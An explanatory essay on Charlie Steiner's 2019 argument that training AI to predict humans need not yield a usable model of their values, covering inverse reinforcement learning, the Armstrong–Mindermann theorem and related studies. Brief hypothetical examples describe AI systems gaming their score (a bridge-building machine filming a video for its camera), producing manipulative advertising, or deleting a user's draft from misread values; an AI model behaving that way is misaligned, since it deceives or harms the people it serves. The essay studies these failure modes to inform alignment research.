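# Charlie Steiner's "Training human models is an unsolved problem"

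## Learning human values through a model of humans

"Training human models is an unsolved problem" is a short essay by Charlie Steiner on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. He published it on the forum LessWrong on 10 May 2019. Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics and, according to his LessWrong profile, works independently on value learning, the plan of having an AI learn human values from data instead of having programmers write them down. He argues that an AI could become very good at predicting people without forming a usable account of what they want, because it could predict them accurately without describing them in terms of beliefs and desires, the way people describe each other. Training would have to aim directly at that human way of modeling people, and Steiner does not know how to set up such training.

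### What value learning is for

People have values but cannot write them down in a form that a computer could run. Steiner compares this to recognizing a cat in a picture, which people do easily but cannot spell out as a procedure. Programmers got computers to recognize cats by giving them many labeled pictures instead of a procedure. Value learning takes the same approach to a harder problem, giving the machine records of what people do and say so that it can work out what they care about.

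LessWrong's reference entry *Value Learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey worried that an agent trained on a reward signal would maximize the signal even where it no longer tracked what mattered. He proposed giving the agent a pool of candidate utility functions, each of which scores how good every outcome is, and assigning each candidate a probability based on what the agent has observed so far. The agent then takes the action with the highest average score across the pool, weighted by those probabilities. Such an agent needs a rule for updating the probabilities when it observes people, and a model of humans is the natural source for that rule. If people mostly act on their values, then someone who walks past a cake gives the agent evidence against the candidates on which she loves cake.

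How much a machine has to learn about human values depends on its job. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function that captures what humans care about in general, so that an AI maximizing it could make the world better for people than they could themselves. Shah starts with the problem of definition, asking whether even unlimited computing power and data would be enough to infer the right utility function. The data could include how a person behaves in any simulated environment, with fake memories. Narrow value learning, which Shah (2019) describes in *What is narrow value learning?*, aims only for behavior that people want within some domain, without guaranteeing it in unfamiliar circumstances.

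In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives examples of both. A narrow learner works out that Christiano wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that he wants to fix a bug without adding new ones. An ambitious learner could keep pursuing his goals after his death. Christiano suspects that narrow learning can do more than it first appears to, since "remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" is also a goal a narrow learner could learn. But he is unsure that anything short of ambitious learning solves the problem in the end, because a clever enough machine will make plans that no human would have thought of, and something has to judge them. Steiner's essay is about ambitious learning, and he worries about which values an AI would preserve into the far future.

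### The scheme with labeled parts

The essay starts with what Steiner calls the easiest kind of value learning. A programmer writes a model of a person by hand, with one part for what the person believes, another for what she values, and a rule that turns the two into predicted actions. Each part contains parameters, numbers that the programmer leaves open. Training adjusts them until the model's predictions match a record of real behavior well. The predictions are only a means of learning the part labeled "values", which the AI then uses as a goal. Steiner recalled in *The AI is the model* (2019) that when he began thinking about value learning, he thought the whole aim was to extract an object purely about preferences and plug it into an AI whose other parts would do the planning.

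Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between a highway and a slower coastal road. The beliefs part of the model holds the travel times she expects. The values part has two unknown parameters, how much she dislikes a minute of driving and how much she enjoys the view. The rule is that she tends to take the road she values more, with some randomness. If she values one road more by an amount *d*, the odds that she takes it are *e*^*d* to 1. When the highway saves ten minutes, she takes each road equally often, so the view must be worth ten minutes of driving to her. When the highway saves only five minutes, she takes the coast three times out of four. Those 3 to 1 odds mean that she values the coast more by ln 3, or about 1.1. This difference is worth five minutes of driving, so each minute lowers a road's value to her by 0.22 and the view raises it by 2.2. An AI could infer these two numbers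 without asking her anything, then use them to plan a drive for her in a country she has never visited. But the numbers depend on the assumptions about her beliefs and her rationality, and Steiner's objections begin with those assumptions.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error which behavior earns the most reward. IRL is the reverse problem, which Ng and Russell (2000) defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior.

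The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states *s*, actions *a*, probabilities *p*(*s′*|*s*, *a*) for where each action leads, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The model assumes that the person acts so as to maximize the expected value of

*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + β*r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + β²*r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

and the algorithm searches for a function *r* under which the observed actions come out as the best ones, or nearly. In Steiner's scheme *r* is the part labeled "values", while *p* sits where the beliefs should go. Many IRL methods simply fill in the truth there. As *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes them, they assume that people plan with a correct picture of how the task works and fall short of the optimum only through random noise.

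A programmer could skip the reward function and train the machine to copy what people do. This is imitation learning, and it doesn't require assuming that people are rational. But it works best in situations like those in the data, and at most it matches the people it copies. A reward function can carry over to new situations. Rawat and Rust's survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes what they believe to be the largest real-world use of IRL so far, a 2024 project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The commuter's choice rule, known as the softmax, is also standard in the work they survey. Chatbot developers do something related when they train reward models on human data, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language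 Model Post-Training* (2025) treats that practice as IRL. The Google Maps project is narrow by Shah's distinction, since it covers how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Shah put nearly all IRL research up to 2019 in the same class.

### Overfitting, regularization and the intentional stance

The commuter's model has two open parameters, but a model rich enough to describe real people would have many more. Steiner looks to neural networks for guidance because engineers often give them far more parameters than the problem requires. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them to reduce the function's errors on a set of examples. Past some point, the errors on those examples keep falling while the errors on new examples start to rise. Steiner likens this problem, called overfitting, to a student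 copying someone else's answers without learning the material.

Engineers have several ways to reduce overfitting. In early stopping, they hold back part of the data, test the network on it during training, and stop when the results on that part are at their best. Regularization changes the training itself, giving up some accuracy on the training examples to do better on new ones. An L2 norm penalty, for example, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a weight stays large only if it improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. With dropout, the training program switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which keeps the network from depending too heavily on any few of them.

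Steiner is interested in the fact that good training tends to find a useful solution, even though an oversized network could fit its examples in countless ways that are useless for anything else. A large network with regularization can even beat every smaller network without it, so shrinking the model is not the only way to deal with too much freedom. By analogy, one might start with a big, complicated model of humans and add a penalty that pushes it toward the sort of solution one wants. Steiner thought the experiment was worth running, but he saw no chance that the L2 norm and dropout would be enough, since human concepts are fuzzy and messy and the standard penalties don't take them into account.

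Steiner's preferred solution is a model that treats people as people treat each other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming it has beliefs and desires and acts on them. Suppose a friend wants a strawberry. You can correctly predict that she will look in the kitchen, or go to the shop if she thinks the kitchen has none, without knowing anything about her biochemistry. Steiner uses the strawberry in a later post, *The artificial intentional stance*, to show that we think of objects in human terms too. You think of the strawberry as something people can get and eat, rather than as a collection of particles. An AI with what he calls an artificial intentional stance, the ability to model people in this way, would need to describe the whole scene in human terms. It would not be enough to take a physical model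 of the world and label one object in it "has desires".

### What Steiner had tried before

Steiner came to this view after a design of another kind had failed. In *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*, which he posted in July 2018, he examined an AI made of three parts:

- An unsupervised learning algorithm, which works from raw data without labels, learns a model of the world and rules for predicting its future states.
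- A supervised algorithm takes some examples that people have labeled as good behavior, together with the world model, and learns to classify which sequences of states are good.
- To act, the AI follows whatever strategies lead to states that the classifier rates strongly as good.

In *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), Abram Demski named this design model-utility learning and explained its appeal with a machine that learns to build bridges. If the machine's score depended on its camera image, it could get full marks by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the lens. A classifier that works on the world model ought to reject this plan, because it involves no bridge. But humans labeled the examples, so the category "situations that humans labeled as bridge-building" fits them at least as well as "bridge-building" does. More examples cannot separate the two categories, because humans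 have to label those too.

Steiner found the same flaw when the target was human values, along with some simpler ones. An image classifier may treat the grass in the background as part of what makes a dog, and a classifier of good outcomes can rely on equally irrelevant features. Greater intelligence makes the main flaw worse. A smart enough system would correctly explain its examples as things humans picked, and might then produce other things humans would pick, such as highly persuasive advertising with no merit. Steiner attributed the failure to a missing skill of reference, the ability to identify what a pointing finger points at. He already suspected that the AI would need Dennett's intentional stance to acquire it.

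Steiner planned two more posts to supply the missing skill but published neither, and in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019) he used the drafts to explain why. The first draft treated reference as a game in which the AI sees some objects and scores points for finding the category that a human would find obvious. He wanted the AI to have short codes for human-obvious concepts and long codes for alien ones. For example, you could teach an ancient Roman to pick out what you mean by "horse" with gestures and broken Latin, even though horses are complicated, but teaching him about potassium-40 would take a long lesson, even though it is physically simple. However, a rule that keeps fitting the data better overrides the preference for short codes, and the best-fitting rule was again "the things the humans would give as examples".

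He next considered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a variant of IRL in which the AI assumes that its data come from another agent who knows the true reward, and tries to learn that reward instead of copying the agent. This seemed to help, because a person who offers only real strawberries as examples is conveying that plastic ones are wrong, even if a good fake could fool her. But the designer must first specify which part of the world is the other agent. Specifying "the humans" is already an act of reference, so the AI could not learn that skill before it understood people.

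The other draft took up that understanding, and it went no better. Steiner tried to describe human preferences on their own terms, through associations, rules of thumb and verbal reasoning, but the resulting models were too fine-grained to contain any basic object that was "the values". In February he wrote that the whole series had rested on the false assumption that one could solve reference separately and then add it to the 2018 design. He now had a better idea of how an AI should use the intentional stance to understand humans, but had made little progress on how to turn that understanding into plans.

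In the May essay, Steiner gives up the more basic assumption that if people just found the "right" human model, they could train it for predictive accuracy and it would learn human values automatically. He leans toward the view that no such model exists, because any model expressive enough to learn human values could also predict people without representing them the way humans do.

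## Why realistic models of people leave their values undetermined

Steiner reached this view through a simpler problem with the hand-written model and its labeled parts. He wants such a model to have both clear values and realistic psychology, but he finds that improving either one makes the other worse.

*Homo economicus*, the economist's imaginary person who always takes the best available action to get what he wants, has the clearest values. If people were like that, an AI could infer their values directly from their behavior. But real people buy lottery tickets, leave their seatbelts off and fall for advertising campaigns. If a programmer builds perfect rationality into the model, the AI can't treat these behaviors as mistakes, so it has to conclude that people see some intrinsic value in lottery tickets and in driving without a belt. It would then try to preserve both into the far future.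 Steiner adds that people are not taking the best possible action to ensure that humanity survives, so this model implies that its survival can't matter much to them.

The obvious fix is to let the modeled person be lazy, biased or bad at foreseeing consequences. This fits people better, but now any odd action could mean either that she wanted the result or that she made a mistake. The more room the programmer leaves for mistakes, the more sets of values fit the same behavior, a problem called underdetermination.

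### A seatbelt calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how little the data settle. Suppose someone wears her seatbelt on 70 percent of trips, and the model gives the probability that she wears it as

P(belt) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(*v* − *b*)))

Here *v* is the value she places on wearing the belt, and *b* is a pull against wearing it that is not one of her values, such as laziness. Her reliability, β, is how closely her choices follow *v* − *b*. This is the commuter's choice rule with a bias added. Wearing the belt on 70 percent of trips means odds of 7 to 3, and the logarithm of 7/3 is about 0.85, so the data determine only that β(*v* − *b*) ≈ 0.85. Watching her for another ten years would only make that estimate more precise.

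With β = 1, three different pairs of values for *v* and *b* all predict that she wears the belt 70 percent of the time. If *v* = 0.85 and *b* = 0, she mildly prefers the belt and fails to wear it only by chance. If *v* = 10.85 and *b* = 10, she cares about it a great deal but is very lazy. If *v* = −1.15 and *b* = −2, she would rather not wear it but usually does, out of a habit she doesn't value. The difference matters when an AI is deciding whether to fit her car with automatic belts, which would greatly help the lazy driver but annoy the one acting from habit.

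Changing her circumstances still leaves *v* undetermined. Suppose a warning chime raises her rate to 90 percent, which puts β(*v* − *b*) at about 2.2. If the chime affects only her laziness, and β is still 1, then it lowered *b* by 1.35. We then know how much *b* changed but not its value before or after, so *v* could still be anything.

The programmer can force an answer by setting *b* to zero. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning do this when they treat people as rational apart from random noise. But a good fit to the data is not evidence that this assumption is true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any pattern of behavior that gives every action a nonzero probability can be explained as noisily rational, but the reward function recovered this way may not be the person's own.

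### Why simple explanations do not settle it

Christiano isolated the difficulty in 2015, years before Steiner, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He gives the AI unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks it for any reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thought even this version was far from solved. The table already covers all her behavior, so more data can't help. The AI lacks a model of her mistakes, which would tell it which parts of her behavior to keep and which to improve on. Engineers normally judge a model by its accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of her, mistakes included, only allows the AI to imitate her. Christiano doubted that describing human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behavior in full. He granted that a simple model of mistakes is good enough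 for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize the difficulty as a theorem. They too assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π, the action she takes in every state. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy, so it must represent all of her rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with her behavior if *p*(*R*) = π.

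Behavior rules out no reward function, and the proof is short. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, and that pair is compatible with the behavior. An AI that has only behavior to go on risks doing very badly, because whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

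Results like this usually lose their force once we prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three compatible pairs that are absurd as accounts of a person but very simple:

- She wants nothing at all, and the planner returns her actual behavior regardless.
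- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does. The reward function gives 1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to every other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She hates everything she does. The reward function gives −1 to whatever action she takes and 0 to every other, and the planner picks the lowest.

In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward function yields the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity. Any compatible pair can also be changed by reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back before planning. This leaves the behavior unchanged and barely lengthens the program, but an AI using the new pair would believe that the person wants the exact opposite of what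 she wants and always fails to get it.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that it must specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments. But the argument depends little on the conjecture. If it is false, the sensible pair ties with the absurd ones, and its reversed counterpart still remains. In Steiner's analogy with neural networks, a penalty on complexity alone would therefore not be enough.

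Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even an AI that could look inside a person, instead of only watching her, would need normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, which favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confident play means he has the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, reading the code would show whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents the cards. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about each other's mistakes.

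### Learning the biases from data

A month after Steiner's essay, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) reported an attempt to learn the planner along with the rewards. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An AI that attributes this to the wrong bias might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft so that she can enjoy rewriting it.

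They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular kinds of task, and it still doesn't exclude the reversed twin. So they added a second assumption, either that the AI is given the person's goals for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the close-to-optimal case, they first trained the AI's model of the planner, a neural network, to imitate a perfect planner, and then let it adapt to the person's behavior.

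The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents, not people, moving around small grids with rewards on seven squares. Some agents were optimal and others were shortsighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half of the twelve also acted with random noise. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the rewards the AI had inferred and measured how much of the available true reward this earned on average.

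| How the AI modeled the demonstrator | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 80% |
| Learned, with 7,000 tasks where the rewards were known | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only with one of the extra assumptions. The version without them was the best at predicting behavior, yet it learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from a perfect planner.

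Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because neural networks were poor planners. When they replaced the network with an exact model of an optimal agent, the share of reward recovered from that agent rose from about 87 to 98 percent. They thought the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning biases. But the exact model failed when the assumption of optimality was wrong, recovering only 9 percent once the same agent acted with some noise. They recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and building in what we already know about human biases.

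### When the ambiguity disappears

Designers of value learning schemes would like to prove that if people really worked as the model describes, the scheme would eventually find the right description of them. Steiner writes that even "fairly tame" models of human bias quickly destroy this guarantee, but he gives no proof.

A recent theorem supports Steiner in one case. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Suppose the gambler remembers every win correctly but counts half of his losses as wins. A machine that pays out 40 percent of the time then seems to him to pay out 70 percent of the time. He will play exactly like an unbiased gambler whose machines actually pay out at the rates he perceives. However long an observer watches their choices,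 he can do no better than guess which gambler is which.

The theorem applies to an observer who doesn't know the true payout rates, and it doesn't cover every bias. Biechy and colleagues also consider confirmation bias, where the user discounts bad results more heavily the more confident he already is. The observer can test for this bias by rigging a machine to lose many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who started out confident enough keeps playing. This test can fail for a fixed bias. Whether the observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching is an open question.

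Steiner's claim is too sweeping as a general rule, because some imperfect people do reveal what they want to an observer who knows how they go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what she likes. If the observer knows only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero, he can learn at most which option is best for her. If he also knows that she is settling into noisily rational choices, with a known degree of noise, he can recover how much she likes each option, on a scale with a fixed total. The noise helps because she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In a similar example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, while an optimist takes the risk and shows which reward she prefers.

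Even a perfectly rational person's behavior leaves some ambiguity about their values, because adding a bonus for arriving in a state and taking it back on leaving doesn't change the best course of action. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments removes this ambiguity, up to a constant. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found is different, and can remain after any number of environments. Another remedy is to know one part of the explanation in advance. For example, economists have inferred what professional tennis players believe about their own serves by assuming that the players want to win.

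Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that the AI's designer knows what the person believes. In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she misses. Her scores don't show how she feels about flaws, so an AI trained on them might end up rewarding flawed code. Adding a fifth piece with a flaw she does notice removes the ambiguity, even though she still misreads the earlier one. In her eyes, the two pieces differ only by the flaw, so the difference between their scores is how much flaws matter to her. In general, the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the examples vary enough to separate all the features she cares about. This improves on treating her scores as the truth, but it deals only with mistakes that come from false beliefs, not with those that come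 from laziness or habit. Lang and Forré also accept that nobody has an exact list of the features people use, and they suggest adapting large AI models to stand in for one.

Background knowledge can also reduce the ambiguity. In an example from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An AI that already knows he hates anchovies should suspect a mistake. De Font-Reaulx adds that people value many things as a means to others, so an AI can infer some values from the rest. A driver who wants to live and knows that seat belts save lives probably values her belt, which counts against *v* = −1.15. This seems right, and people surely understand each other partly in this way. But the AI must either be told that she wants to live or infer it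 from other behavior, which is ambiguous in the same way.

If the ambiguity remains, an AI can still act cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose collecting every reward function that fits the evidence and choosing the option whose worst result across all of them is least bad. They also calculate how bad that result could be, so that the designer knows when to ask for more evidence. The uncertainty about *v* is harmless when predicting how often the driver will buckle up, but not when deciding on the automatic belts, since either decision might be badly wrong. The method also needs some assumption about how behavior relates to values before it can exclude any reward function. Without one, every reward function fits, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's worst case.

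### On what grounds an unworn seatbelt is irrational

A commenter on Steiner's essay questioned the seatbelt example, asking on what grounds going without a belt is irrational. The commenter also asked whether you would speed while driving a friend to the hospital, and whether you would rather have a certain dollar, a 10 percent chance of $10 or a 1 percent chance of $100. All three options are worth a dollar on average, so someone who picks the long shot may like long shots, and perhaps people who buy lottery tickets do too.

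Steiner agreed that no action is irrational in itself. You could describe a person as a collection of atoms, use physics to predict her next movement, and say that she assigns that movement high utility. She would then be perfectly rational, whatever she did. Steiner credits this point to Rohin Shah, and it amounts to Armstrong and Mindermann's pair in which she wants exactly what she does. Steiner replied that people use "irrational" to describe a way of choosing, and a description in terms of atoms contains no choices or conflicts between values. You can say that an action goes against her values only if you take the intentional stance and describe her as someone who has them. He calls driving without a seatbelt "usually dumb" because people don't want to die, and he knows of no more universal sense in which it is irrational. Someone could assign people values that make going without a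 belt always right, and Steiner worries that a badly designed AI would do this.

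## Why accurate prediction need not reveal what people want

Steiner's answer to the commenter takes for granted an AI that already describes people as having values. His main argument is that training for prediction may never produce one. He doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for predicting people accurately.
2. Any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people without using beliefs and desires.
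3. The human way of modeling people is neither the most accurate nor the simplest.
4. So training for accuracy, even with ordinary regularization, does not select the human way.

Premise 1 just describes the kind of training Steiner has in mind. The friend who wants a strawberry illustrates premise 2. A network could predict her trip to the kitchen by representing her desire and her belief that there are strawberries there. It could instead store many correlations between the time of day, her last meal and her movements, and might predict the trip just as well.

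Premise 3 is about which description of a person an AI would choose. Talk of beliefs and desires predicts that a person will go to the kitchen, but not the second at which she will stand up. A detailed enough model of her nerves and muscles could predict both. Simplicity doesn't favor the human description either, since Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd accounts of a person are about as simple as any account can be. Steiner has suggested elsewhere that an AI looking for his values in whatever terms predict best might come up with "Charlie wants to emit CO2", because he emits it all day. He thought the AI might need a separate ontology for people, a set of basic concepts in which human-level things are simple even though the predictions are worse.

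These premises support the conclusion that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a usable account of anyone's values. Steiner leans toward a stronger conclusion, that no "right" human model exists which would learn values automatically if trained for accuracy. That doesn't follow just because every model could predict people in some inhuman way, since training might not find that way. For example, a model too small to keep track of nerves and muscles might predict people best in terms of their beliefs and desires.

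The alignment researcher John Wentworth discussed this possibility in a later exchange about GPT-3, collected in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*. He argued that with unlimited computing power, the best predictor simulates low-level physics and contains human values only in the way physical humans do. With less power, a network has to use more abstract concepts. Wentworth thought a wide range of training setups would probably settle on the right level of abstraction for human values, but that nobody could tell whether a particular setup had done so, so he called relying on this a crapshoot.

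He also expected a system with enough computing power to drop the concept "koala" in favor of "physical process which generates the label koala". John_Maxwell objected that if both concepts classify every picture correctly, training won't favor either. That is true of an easy set of koala pictures, but the two concepts give different answers where the labels are wrong, and people make many more mistakes about what is good for them than about koalas.

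### Values as a byproduct

Steiner concedes that an AI can learn something useful without being trained for it directly. One of his examples is word2vec, a program that learns to predict a word from its neighbors. It gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Engineers then discard the predictions and keep the vectors, because words with related meanings end up with related numbers. The program was not trained to solve analogies, but subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

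GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, is closer to what Steiner needs. It had learned only to predict the next word of a text, but if you type a question about the year of Magna Carta, followed by "A:", the most likely next words are also the answer. If a model learned human values as a byproduct in this way, people might extract them by studying how its outputs depend on its inputs, without identifying which neurons represent them. The part of the hand-written model labeled "values" would then be unnecessary.

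The information you can extract this way depends on what the model predicts. You could use a network trained on the commuter's trips to estimate how often she takes the coastal road, but not how much she values the view. You can ask a language model about the view directly, but its answer is a prediction of what people would write. In the exchange about GPT-3, David Xu argued that such predictions are a poor guide to what people want, even if the model represents human values internally. He said the humans who write moral philosophy are confused and don't use the phrase "human values" consistently enough to tie it to that representation.

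### A penalty that someone would have to learn

If accuracy doesn't select the human way of modeling people, one could add a penalty that does. The L2 norm can be written in one line, but a penalty that favors the artificial intentional stance would have to detect whether a network is treating someone as having beliefs and desires, and nobody knows how to write that down. Steiner supposes that this penalty might have to be learned by machine too. But then another training process has to teach a machine what counts as modeling people the human way, and that process needs its own standard. He asks how to ground this recursion but gives no answer.

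The regress is hard to stop because a classifier of human-like models could go wrong in the same way as the classifier in Steiner's 2018 design, by learning what people label instead of what they mean. The regress would end if people could write down the standard at some stage, or if the unintended lessons at that stage were harmless. Steiner doesn't rule out either, and concludes only that training might have to explicitly use the fact that we want the AI to think about humans as humans do.

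### The exchange of July 2019

On 8 July 2019 Steiner restated the argument in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*. Armstrong had proposed collecting many small preferences and combining them into a utility function. Each preference was a judgment that A is better than B, together with the mental model the person was using. Steiner liked this more than most proposals, but it reminded him of the years when researchers designed features for image recognition by hand, before bigger models and more computing power did better. He compared the field to someone drawing the blueprint of a dam before knowing much about steel and water.

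Steiner gave the problem of prediction as an example of this missing knowledge. He wrote that human values "only appear in a narrow zone of abstraction", above biology and below population statistics, and that scoring an AI only on prediction pushes it toward a lower level. In May he had argued that training need not lead an AI to the human description, but he had not said which way training would push it.

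Steiner considered training a model on sensory data together with text from people, then calling up the concept you want by typing its name. This shortcut looks more important today than it did then. He expected it to fail given enough resources, because the model would come to encode the world differently from us and would no longer generalize as we do. He added that there might still be some way to "cheat" in practice.

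A commenter asked why Steiner was so confident, since the commenter's own values included a healthy body, which is biology, and a large population of happy people, which is population statistics. The commenter thought an AI that could express those values in lower-level terms sounded like a good thing. Steiner replied that he meant the language in which people state their values. Someone who wants to be "healthy" doesn't specify what each organ should be doing. With today's technology, the two descriptions might lead to the same medical care. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep particular organs would refuse.

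The commenter also thought the argument proved too much, since human brains encode the world differently from one another, yet a traveler can learn the values of people abroad. Steiner accepted part of this, saying that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree widely about trolley problems and utopias. He suspected that the traveler succeeds by learning which concepts the locals use. He thought someone who saw only a snippet of the locals' behavior and couldn't talk to them would do much worse, and that many value learning schemes put an AI in that position.

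The commenter's main objection was that all of this is ordinary generalization, the central problem of machine learning. Researchers will need algorithms that generalize better to build very capable AI, so those algorithms will be available for learning values too. For the cases that remain in dispute, the AI can use what machine learning researchers call active learning. It would find every reasonable way to extend what it has learned, invent examples where these extensions give different results, and ask people about those examples until it is confident of what they want.

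Steiner answered that an algorithm can't generalize well from nothing. Dropout helps image classifiers because the boundaries between categories of images tend to be smooth, and the people who use dropout know that. Picking out human values from everything else an AI could learn about people would take similar knowledge, and more of it. He then separated three things that "generalize well" can mean for an AI trained on people's answers to moral questions:

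- It predicts answers to more questions of the same kind. Most work on classifying images and sentences aims at this.
- It predicts answers to questions raised by situations unlike any in its training. Steiner compares this to learning to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then being asked for 33.
- It gives better answers than the flawed ones it learned from, as when a program learns Atari games from human players and ends up playing better than they do. This often requires a model of the human expert.

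Steiner argued that getting better at predicting people's answers to familiar kinds of questions would not automatically enable an AI to predict their answers in new situations, or to give answers they would wish they had thought of themselves. A commenter thought active learning could get from the second ability to the third, but Steiner didn't trust people's answers that far. People do worse in unfamiliar situations, and they may say foolish things about the distant future to protect their self-image. An AI that asks about whatever it is least sure of may end up asking the questions people are worst at answering, and then treat the answers as strong evidence.

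The commenter's proposal would help a lot with ordinary cases. The unbelted driver's habits cannot show whether she would like automatic belts, but she can probably tell you. But her reply is still behavior, and using it as evidence means assuming that she is honest and knows what she wants. That assumption seems reasonable for seatbelts but much less so for the far future, which is what worried Steiner.

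### Centaur and the prediction of choices

Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, is the best recent test of how far prediction can go without a hand-written theory. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, turned 160 experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They kept the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B fixed and trained added weights equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. Only the words recording a participant's response counted toward the training score, so the model learned to predict what people choose rather than how experimenters phrase instructions.

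Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants and several whole experiments for testing. They scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. They compared Centaur with Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
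| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made. The cognitive models' score of 0.56 corresponds to about 57 percent. Centaur scored better than them in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them.

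Centaur also played some experiments by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In one, the two-step task, a player picks a spaceship that usually flies to a particular planet and then looks for treasure on arrival. Some people repeat whatever choice last led to treasure, while others work out which ship is likely to reach the better planet. Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mix of strategies.

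Critics have questioned whether this tells us anything about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step toward a "model of behavior *sans* cognition", because it offers no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not humans produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur reproduces the mix of strategies in the two-step task, but finds no explicit mechanism in it for evaluating a spaceship by where it leads. Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn their model into a theory of cognition.

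Centaur is partial evidence for premise 2 of Steiner's argument. It predicts people well, although nobody built beliefs or desires into it and no part of it is labeled "values". But it may still use concepts like these internally, because Llama, the model it was built on, had already learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain each other by what they want and believe. So the lack of an explicit mechanism doesn't show that Centaur predicts people in an inhuman way.

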